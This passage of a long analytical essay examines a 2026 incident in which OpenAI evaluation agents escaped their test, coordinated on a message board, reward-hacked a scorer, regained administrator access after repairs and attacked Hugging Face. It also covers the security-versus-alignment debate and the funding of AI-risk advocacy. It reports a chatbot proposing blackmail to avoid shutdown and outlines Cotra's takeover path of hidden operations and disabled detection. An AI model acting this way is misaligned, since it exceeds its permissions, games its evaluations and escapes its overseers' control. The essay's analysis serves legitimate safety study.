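- On 4 July the agents' heavy use of an internal system made it crash. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it.
- OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' messages were.

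A new message board appeared a day after the tests resumed. An ordinary rule requiring staff to stop any test that compromises an internal system would have interrupted this sequence on 27 June, whatever the agents' aims were.

But the warnings were also about the models. The people on call treated the unusual network traffic as a network problem, and OpenAI closed one route without changing the agents' behaviour. An alignment researcher who saw the same alert might have asked why agents with separate tasks were passing each other notes, and whether they would do it again after the repair.

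### The alignment reading

Alignment researchers care most that the agents acted despite having evidence that their developers did not want them to. OpenAI itself wrote that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that the danger now starts before a model is released. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him: "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already."

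OpenAI's report contains evidence that training encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI also reviewed its records and found that, during the training runs behind the attack, agents began to cheat and probe systems outside the task more often, and their unauthorised messages became more serious.

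This is reward mis-specification in systems far more capable than the simple ones in Thorstad's examples. The July agents could plan over several days, divide up work and find new flaws in professional software, but they still learned to pursue the score instead of the task.

Several people who studied the attack stress that the agents meant no harm. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace said the models had a legitimate goal and found an unexpected way to reach it. Both remarks are compatible with the view that the models were misaligned. An agent that breaks into a company without malice, only because doing so might help with its task, is close to what Carlsmith describes.

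The better objection is that OpenAI had created unusual conditions by giving persistent agents impossible tasks, large computing budgets and reduced safeguards. Agents on the message board also received assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. In follow-up experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products.

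These figures suggest that the risk in customer use is much smaller than it was in the July test. But OpenAI has an interest in calling the event rare, and its own report describes similar behaviour outside hacking tests. In May an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some linked files, so it tried to break through to the internet to get them. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents share what they find. It would cut 700 attackers to roughly seven, but in July a single agent found the way in that hundreds of others then used.

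Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation and earlier testing help but don't solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. The July agents were not much smarter than their builders, so his point is about later models.

### How each side can name the cause

A break-in depends on how well the developer has isolated the model and on how the model behaves. There are four combinations.

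| | Model keeps to its instructions | Model ignores its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation is sound | Nothing happens | Researchers see the bad behaviour, and nobody outside suffers |
| Isolation is unsound | The gap does no harm and may go unnoticed | The model breaks into somebody's systems |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because it required both poor isolation and agents that departed from their instructions. If the isolation had been sound, OpenAI would have had alarming transcripts but no victim. Some flaws in its software would have gone undiscovered if the agents had kept to their instructions, and the test score would have been lower. Correcting either failure would have prevented the attack, so people who blame poor security and people who blame misaligned models can both truthfully say that the failure they point to was necessary.

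People tend to blame an accident on whatever they didn't expect. After a house fire, an inspector blames a faulty wire rather than the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. A security engineer expects untrusted programs to misbehave and is surprised by the missing barrier, while an alignment researcher expects barriers to fail eventually and is more troubled when an agent goes through one that has.

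Suppose that isolation fails in one test run in 1,000, and that one model in 100 would attack an outsider if it could. If the two failures are independent, they occur together in one run in 100,000, and a company that launches 50,000 agents would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one break-in. Making either failure ten times rarer would reduce that chance to about 5%, so on these invented figures the company should choose the cheaper improvement.

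The July failures were not independent, because the agents' search for a way out defeated the isolation. A capable model that ignores its instructions can therefore move itself from the top row of the table to the bottom one. This supports the alignment researchers, because isolation that is good enough for an obedient model may fail against a disobedient one. It also supports the engineers' demand for several barriers, since one undiscovered flaw should not be enough to let an agent out.

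The open-connection cases fit the table less neatly. If a model attacks a real company because its instructions describe the company as a simulated target, the case belongs in the bottom-left cell, even though someone is harmed. Better alignment would not have helped, because the model was already doing as it was told. Poor security is therefore a more convincing explanation for a mistaken capture-the-flag exercise than for the attack on Hugging Face, where it explains only half of what went wrong.

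### The charge of denialism

In July, before the full reports, technology journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that many educated people were dismissing AI safety concerns almost entirely, despite the recent attack. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cited replies he had received on Bluesky. Some called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, or that the models had only imitated hacker stories in their training data.

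Newton answered that the incident would be an odd way to advertise, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, had not noticed for days and had ended up in a matter involving law enforcement. The order of events supports him, because Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. A stunt would have needed Hugging Face's help or a lot of luck. Newton responded to the point about intentions by saying that a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether the thief is sentient. He also held that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but don't fully control them, and he saw no conflict between these claims.

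His label fits people who deny that anything serious happened, but not Goller or Kolochenko, who accept that the models attacked real companies and want somebody held to account. Both also raised the possibility of publicity-seeking. Newton compares the marketing theory to the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. But climate scientists publish measurements that others can check, and when he wrote, the public had little beyond the companies' own statements.

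James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who works on security, praised OpenAI and Anthropic in a Harvard Gazette interview for publishing anything at all. He found their explanations plausible but said outsiders could not fully verify them. Asked whether the disclosures might be a boast in disguise, he said it was certainly possible. He added that a sizable minority of security researchers are skeptical of such announcements, and that some suspect earlier escapes went unreported.

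Mickens saw merit in both readings. He said the incidents showed that even the leading companies can't guarantee alignment in all situations, and he also wanted stronger isolation. His research group had published a paper the year before on making escapes harder, and some people had told him he was guarding against science fiction. He also saw a failure of governance, because nobody has settled who decides what counts as aligned behaviour, or how much speed to give up for safety. His views count against the idea that security experts and AI safety researchers must be on opposite sides.

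### The October letter

On 13 October a group of scientists called for both remedies in an open letter. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reported that dozens of Canadian academics had signed it. The reported number of signatures rose from more than 200 to 463 (from 34 countries), and then to 499. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* quotes the letter's central claim, that the world needs "both more AI safety research and more emphasis on containment technologies and procedures".

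The signatories made three recommendations:

- Organisations that build, test or use AI models capable of cyberattacks should begin by keeping them physically or logically cut off from outside networks, a measure known as air gapping.
- An international body should set standards for alignment and for forms of containment that allow more access, and should keep a record of failures.
- Companies should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

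*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the scientists called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger isolation could have prevented. They also considered voluntary promises insufficient. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

Hinton and Bengio endorsed the security engineers' complaint by signing. That counts against the claim that people who fear extinction don't care about established practice. It doesn't show that they cared before July, and it isn't evidence that they are competent in security.

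Air gapping would have prevented the open-connection cases and made the attack on Hugging Face far harder. But a company can't keep a model offline permanently if it wants to sell an assistant that books flights or repairs websites. The signatories treat disconnection as a starting point and, according to Infocom, want the permissions of connected models to reflect how poorly anyone can predict what those models will do. Deciding which permissions are safe depends partly on alignment research, so any model used outside testing needs both remedies.

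### What the break-ins imply about extinction

The October signatories predict damage to critical infrastructure, which is far less severe than human extinction. The Center for AI Safety concedes that the damage from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents appears to have been limited. It is more worried that AI abilities are improving much faster than computer security, and it expects robust containment to take years.

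The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers intend, and some evidence that agents seek general-purpose power. Of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample, 66 said they joined partly out of a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, beyond anything their own task required. Wijk and colleagues found agents that described gaining general capabilities as useful to the whole group. That resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, though on a small scale and in a test that rewarded hacking.

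The agents were less attached to survival, another of Bostrom's intermediate goals. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory gives an agent a reason to survive only while survival helps it reach a goal, and many of these agents had concluded that they could no longer pass their own task.

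The record is mixed on whether people could regain control. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing where it came from, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. Some of the agents that lost access noted this and waited. However, OpenAI's repairs in early July failed within days, and on 19 July agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an internal system. They undid a correction that OpenAI thought it had made, though as far as anyone knows they were not trying to outlast their developers.

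How much the incidents should change anyone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how surprising they were. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might think a break-in like July's had an 80% chance of happening by now if AI is on course to cause extinction, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The break-in should then raise their estimate to about 18%. If the second chance were 70% instead, their estimate should rise only to about 11%. Security engineers, who expected poorly isolated hacking agents to hack things, have reason to use the 70% figure and change their minds very little.

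In July, people ended the attack by revoking credentials and shutting down machines, and the agents had not prepared effectively for either. If agents foresaw a shutdown and copied themselves beforehand to somewhere their developers could not reach, that would be much stronger evidence that people might lose control permanently.

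## The middle view: sincere warnings, mistaken diagnosis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor blame the July attack on OpenAI's negligence, as many security specialists do. They also agree with the AI safety community that keeping AI agents under control is an unsolved problem that needs urgent work. But they don't think AI is on course to kill everyone.

On 14 September 2026, they gave their view of the break-ins in an essay of more than 13,000 words for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A second essay, in October, covered the public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation.

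### What "normal technology" means

The newsletter is named after an essay they published in April 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool rather than something like a new species. It can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In the newsletter's copy, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea.

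They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital that wants the model to read X-rays needs someone to build a product around it. The hospital then has to test the product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that many such bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects, good or bad.

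In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their answer to misuse is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them.

They see AI as an amplifier of dangers that already exist, and their main example in the October essay for AI as Normal Technology is pandemics. A 2019 report that warned of a deadly respiratory disease estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. An AI that helps someone design a disease makes this lack of preparation more dangerous.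 Stocks of masks and fast vaccine production would help against the disease whether or not AI helped create it.

Some of the dangers they have in mind are slow. For example, chatbots send fewer readers to news sites than search engines do, which speeds the decline of journalism, but no single day's loss is big enough to cause alarm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis is that the effects of AI will grow gradually, so people can notice problems and respond while the damage is still small. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they summarize one essay as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts".

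### Control before alignment

Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, says that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the September essay for AI as Normal Technology that either known control measures or existing norms for running an organisation would have stopped it. But they disagree with security practitioners who regard control as largely solved. They argue that companies can't rely on 30-year-old security methods because agents keep becoming more capable and control has to keep pace.

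Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with much of AI's commercial success. But they think it has received far more attention and investment than any other defence, even though people in AI say they believe in having several layers. So they expect an extra dollar spent on control to prevent more harm than one spent on alignment.

They want that money to go to three things:

- research on controlling more capable agents;
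- tools that make existing research easy to use;
- changes inside companies, so that staff actually use the tools.

The tools are not enough on their own, as OpenAI's record shows. Its staff saw an alarm on 27 June and advised that the test could continue, so a better alarm might have changed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI control to become a job in its own right and a part of every other job, as cybersecurity has. They also want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They prefer to "pace the frontier" through standards for company governance, because these would get companies out of the habit of moving fast and breaking things.

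These measures are for companies that don't intend any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users. That is too strong when a criminal depends on a company's own service, since the company can refuse his requests or close his account. It is closer to the truth when he downloads a freely available model and retrains it on his own machines. The remaining defence is then to protect whatever he might attack.

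They treat cyberattacks as the urgent case because AI agents can carry them out by themselves. They find it plausible, though not certain, that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders. One reason for doubt is that most cybercriminals use simple methods and have more trouble making money from a break-in than breaking in. They also call for specific defences against engineered disease and the risks of military AI.

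### Whether control can keep up

Zvi Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from the attack. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he wrote that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving. He thinks companies must fix the training that produces this behaviour but don't know how.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander also traces the attack to training. He argues that rewarding an agent for completing tasks teaches it to want success and the general abilities that bring it, and he calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing such goals in unintended ways. If he is right, barriers around the model don't remove the cause, and each stronger model will put more pressure on them.

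Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that existing control measures could have contained the agents of July 2026, but this is weak evidence that control will work on the agents of 2029. They say they are only cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, and only if companies and governments invest in it.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project attributed to them the view that control is sufficient without alignment. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the milder claim that alignment helps but isn't enough. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether additional money should go to alignment or control, which depends on how quickly control gets harder as models improve.

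Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, makes a point in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that helps their case. He argues that even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could impose the solution on every AI company, so people should expect to live alongside capable and poorly aligned agents. But a company that is careless about alignment will probably be careless about control too. The defences around possible targets would then be the only protection against agents that nobody responsible is watching.

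### Why they think the warnings are wrong

In their October essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most people assume those raising the alarm are geniuses and ask only whether they are benevolent or evil. Narayanan and Kapoor think it more likely that they are sincere but mistaken. They also doubt that anyone coordinated the response to Coxon's post, and attribute its unanimity to an anxious community that was eager to talk to journalists.

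Narayanan and Kapoor say the AI safety community treats a rogue agent as inherently catastrophic because it assumes such an agent could do endless harmful things. They would rather identify the particular harms and defend against each. One reply is that an agent cleverer than the defenders would look for a harm they had missed. This reply matters only if agents become that much cleverer than people, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. Alexander's answer to Pinker also applies here, since an agent could be better than people at finding gaps in defenses even if the usual idea of superintelligence made no sense.

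Narayanan and Kapoor take some catastrophes seriously. They consider Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet somewhat hyperbolic but not obviously impossible. Five years ago, Narayanan was teaching students that cascading failures could bring down almost the whole internet for a long time, with consequences that might alter civilisation. But he and Kapoor reject the inference from a broken internet to human extinction.

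A similar position appears in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that workable remedies are closer at hand. They claim no expertise in AI, so they base their argument on what happened with other technologies.

### Whether the warnings do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor call the extinction warnings counterproductive as well as wrong. Their first concern, which resembles the Distraction Argument, is that the warnings draw attention away from insecure software. The summer's hacks produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and predictions drew orders of magnitude more coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Many more say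 they are concerned when a pollster asks about AI directly.

The 2025 essay also argues that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make the problems such technologies bring, such as inequality, much worse. For example, a law that let only a few licensed companies build advanced AI might make those companies richer and more powerful without preventing any catastrophe.

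*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who repair today's systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk, so the public argument poorly reflects the research.

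Some people on the other side also want to keep the subjects apart. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly need different names. Separate names might keep the engineers from being associated with extinction warnings, but they could also mean that work on fair lending gets even less attention.

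Events since Coxon's resignation pose some difficulty for critics of the warnings. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to American voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI then ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Soares told a reporter that a meeting with one member of Congress grew to include at least six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do.

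Narayanan and Kapoor care about better policy, which more attention does not necessarily produce. Trump's "hoax" posts fit Kasirzadeh's fear that talk of extinction makes the whole subject easy to dismiss. But two weeks later his administration obtained a voluntary agreement from six companies on outside scrutiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor also praise the safety community for keeping up pressure on companies after the hacks. Fear of extinction motivated many of the people who applied that pressure, and they might not have worked as hard without it. Representative Greg Casar, for instance, had become worried by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Mowshowitz thinks this prepared him to react to the attack on Hugging Face.

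### What Narayanan and Kapoor got wrong

The September essay lists several errors in their earlier work. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before customers use it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast models could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

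The first error matters most to their theory. Much of its reassurance comes from the time businesses need to adopt AI, but an agent can do damage during testing, before any business adopts it. In July, the agents did their damage before the research model that most of them ran on had any customers.

The misplaced trust weakens the claim that people can keep control without drastic laws, because that claim assumes somebody will use the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by calling for liability and governance standards, which go beyond voluntary good practice but fall far short of a ban.

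These errors also partly support a critic they had answered in May. He argued that AI is abnormal because its risks emerge without even its developers knowing, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. For example, OpenAI had not expected its isolated agents to build a message board.

### Whether small incidents are a gradual warning

Narayanan and Kapoor count the summer's incidents as support for the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became widely known when the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely.

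Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Morris worm a good analogy for what may be about to happen. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* recounts how, on 2 November 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread uncontrollably to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and the shock led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor hope AI will follow the same pattern, although the worm, unlike a series of AI models, did not get more capable every few months.

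People who fear extinction expected early failures too. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that he and others had foreseen such events and tried to warn about them for years. If both theories predict small, visible failures, seeing such failures doesn't show which theory is right. They are evidence mainly against the views that AI agents would never misbehave or that the first serious misbehaviour would be fatal.

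Selection is also a problem, because people can count only the incidents they discover. Suppose ten groups of agents break their developers' rules and investigators catch the four clumsiest. The investigators would conclude that rogue agents are clumsy, even if the other six groups were not.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, doubts that the agents' clumsiness is reassuring. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she points out that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and thinks they could easily have hidden their tracks better if they had been trying to fool people. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent that edited a test so it would pass. Compared with that, she writes, the July attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

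That is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. But Cotra also describes how AI agents could take power. First, they set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to detect it. They then recruit newer models, while the company hands more of its work to them. Once governments and armed forces also depend on the same AI systems, the agents can take power. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027. She said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that July "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

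Even if harm grows gradually, people may not respond in time. Suppose each serious incident does ten times as much damage as the last, and companies need a year to correct the weakness it exposes. If the incidents come two years apart, each correction is ready before the next incident. If they come every three months, incidents are doing ten thousand times as much damage as the first by the time the first correction takes effect. In July, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents had a universal method of cheating within four hours of starting their message board. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to Hugging Face.

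People also have to pay attention to a warning for it to help. In *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blogger argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and asks why it made an impression when other incidents hadn't. If the answer is mostly luck or timing, visible failures offer less protection than the continuity hypothesis suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody yet knows whether the outcry will change how companies behave, and call this a test of their framework. The promises Anthropic and other companies made in the autumn don't settle that question.

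### What would count against each side

Finding that agents had run a hidden operation inside an AI company for many months would be strong evidence against the continuity hypothesis. Sourbut lists this kind of infiltration, along with a model's full escape from its developer's computers, as rogue activity that is still hypothetical. Another attack like July's at a company that had studied the first one would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it would show that people had noticed the danger and still failed to respond. Their preference for control would look mistaken if well-funded barriers kept failing against each new model.

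The extinction argument would lose support if, without any breakthrough in alignment, several generations of much more capable agents broke rules less often even when they had a real opportunity to break them. Evaluators would need to look for hidden operations as well as visible ones, and people on both sides would have to agree beforehand on what a thorough search involves. Cotra's forecast is easier to check. If evaluators in March 2027 gave the best agents a realistic chance to set up a hidden operation and the agents couldn't do it, she would have been wrong about the timing. If the agents could do it, it would still be unclear whether they would try it unprompted.

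*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, provides a neutral scale of five warning levels, numbered from 0 to 4. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in real use. The Hugging Face attack arguably belongs at Level 2, because it began in a controlled test but ended in another company's working systems. Both sides can accept that rating, but they disagree about whether companies will fix the weaknesses before incidents reach higher levels. A record of which fixes held would therefore be more informative than a longer list of break-ins.

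An uneventful 2027 would be weaker evidence against the warnings than many sceptics may claim. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that people who took the possibility of an early catastrophe seriously should then lose some credibility, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton's chances at 99%. The comparison doesn't apply to anyone who had called catastrophe in 2027 nearly certain.

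## Whether the warnings are coordinated, and by whom

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone organised the reaction to Coxon's post, because an anxious community was already eager to talk to journalists. Other critics are sure that somebody did. Some blame wealthy donors in effective altruism, who they say created the alarm and still direct it, while others blame the AI companies, which they say profit from fear.

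The word "coordinated" can describe at least four situations:

- Shared belief: people give similar warnings because they accept the same argument.
- Shared funding: the same donors pay many of the people who give the warnings.
- Joint publicity: people agree when and how to spread a message.
- Concealed direction: somebody decides what others will say, and hides it.

The AI warnings would be a plot only if someone secretly directed them. Two medical charities could hold the same view of a disease, depend on the same foundation and publish their reports on the same morning without anyone telling either of them what to conclude. Showing secret direction takes specific evidence, such as an instruction, a payment that depended on the message, or a witness.

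### A billion dollars from a few donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Her map contains hundreds of think tanks, non-profits, university labs and blogs. She says that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The largest by far is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Others include Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, who was later convicted of fraud.

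Large-scale funding clearly exists, though the exact total is Weiss-Blatt's own figure. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, and objected only to the idea that it spreads science-fiction gloom.

Sacks went further and inferred that the money had changed public opinion. He pointed to polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes, though, including the countries' media, their politics and people's trust in government. And if the donors had spent $1 billion to make Americans fear extinction, they had not had much success by then. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work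 on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Much of the money also funded things other than publicity. Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Inquirer reports that over the past decade donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants aimed at elite institutions. This spending created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. That is real political influence, and voters may reasonably want to know who paid for it.

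A grant can have this influence without changing anyone's mind. A donor who fears extinction will fund researchers who already fear it, and those researchers can then work full time, hire staff and talk to officials, which makes the warnings more prominent. To show that donors direct the warnings, a critic would need cases in which a grant recipient changed their view to please a donor, or lost money for refusing to.

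### What effective altruists once kept quiet

Weiss-Blatt has also looked for deliberate concealment. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt, she argues that the movement's founders cared most about AI from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes a 2011 post in which an influential member told a high-school student that a careers project was right to talk in public about saving lives and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). She also quotes a 2015 post by Scott Alexander, who wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

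These posts are good evidence that some leading members wanted to manage what newcomers heard, but weaker evidence for Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors. The members posted on public forums, and by 2016 Open Philanthropy and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had openly made AI a priority. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a 2019 guide that told members to mention a wide range of causes, so that newcomers wouldn't feel tricked.

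The posts also fit badly with the claim that effective altruists invented the danger as propaganda. They wanted to keep their fear of extinction quiet because they expected it to put people off, and a movement that had made up a scare to win support would hardly have hidden it.

### Sponsored videos and unnamed donors

The community has since become much more vocal. ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays popular YouTube channels to cover the risk. The Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science show got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form gives a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen video makers for eight weeks on condition that 60% of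 their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

All of this is joint publicity, and most of it is done openly. It doesn't always require agreement. Green told the newspaper he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Online audiences can push creators to make more alarming claims than any sponsor asks for. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. Audience demand explains some exaggerated coverage better than a plan by donors does, because YouTubers get more views by finding the most frightening true detail.

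A student protest campaign called Irreplaceable comes closer to concealment. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign launched on 28 August, offered organisers $2,000 a week and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. The campaign wants AI paused and placed under public control. Its privacy page names two funds but no donors. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and an announcement to the effective altruism community said the campaign originated there.

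Students have good reason to ask who is paying for a movement that looks like their own. But the campaign's link to the center was public, even if the donors' names weren't. The campaign recruits protesters, and it did not shape the opinions of researchers such as Hinton, who was warning about extinction years earlier.

### Coxon's first two days

The strongest evidence of joint publicity comes from Coxon. He says in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Hindustan Times profile that draws on an interview with him, that he decided on his own to leave the industry and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Those people quickly spread his statements. They included researchers at non-profits, some of whose funders have connections to effective altruism.

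The timing of the first reposts fits this version of events. According to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, three AI policy campaigners shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The French magazine L'ADN, summarising what Sacks said on his podcast, lists Tallinn instead of Kokotajlo among the early sharers. Either way, the newsletter is right that three campaigners are unlikely to have been watching an almost unused account by chance, so some of them probably knew the post was coming.

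A better-known claim is that The Wall Street Journal published its article about the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The newsletter presents this as fact, but L'ADN says that Sacks got it from an acquaintance and that nobody can check it any more because the newspaper has updated the article. If the claim is true, it would mean that Coxon had given the newspaper an interview in advance and asked it to wait, as authors and scientific journals routinely do.

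On 24 September, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, published a report that embarrassed Coxon. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises it. Pirate Wires had seen an email in which a communications firm called DEY. tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, and two people familiar with the matter said the firm was working with him. The firm has advised MIRI, and its clients have included Yudkowsky and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, so its client list covers more than one side of the AI debate.

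On the same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He answered, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires.

He gave The Washington Post a narrower denial. Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the Post's article, quotes its paraphrase that he "didn’t work with any organizations to promote his announcement before posting it". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he told the Post he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the message, but only after posting it. RedState is a partisan site and its report is second-hand, but the admission is consistent with the Post's article.

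If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon's answer to Fox was misleading. Even his own account of seeking advice is hard to reconcile with that answer, unless he thought "third parties" meant paid organisations. That is a reason to be careful with what he says about his publicity, but it isn't evidence that anyone else decided he should resign or wrote his warning for him. Asianet notes that the Pirate Wires report doesn't show his warnings were fabricated.

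People also stated details with more certainty as they repeated them. RedState reports as fact that the firm had booked interviews for Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires' own summary attributes that claim to one unnamed source. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the summary on a discussion forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The claim may be true but remains unverified.

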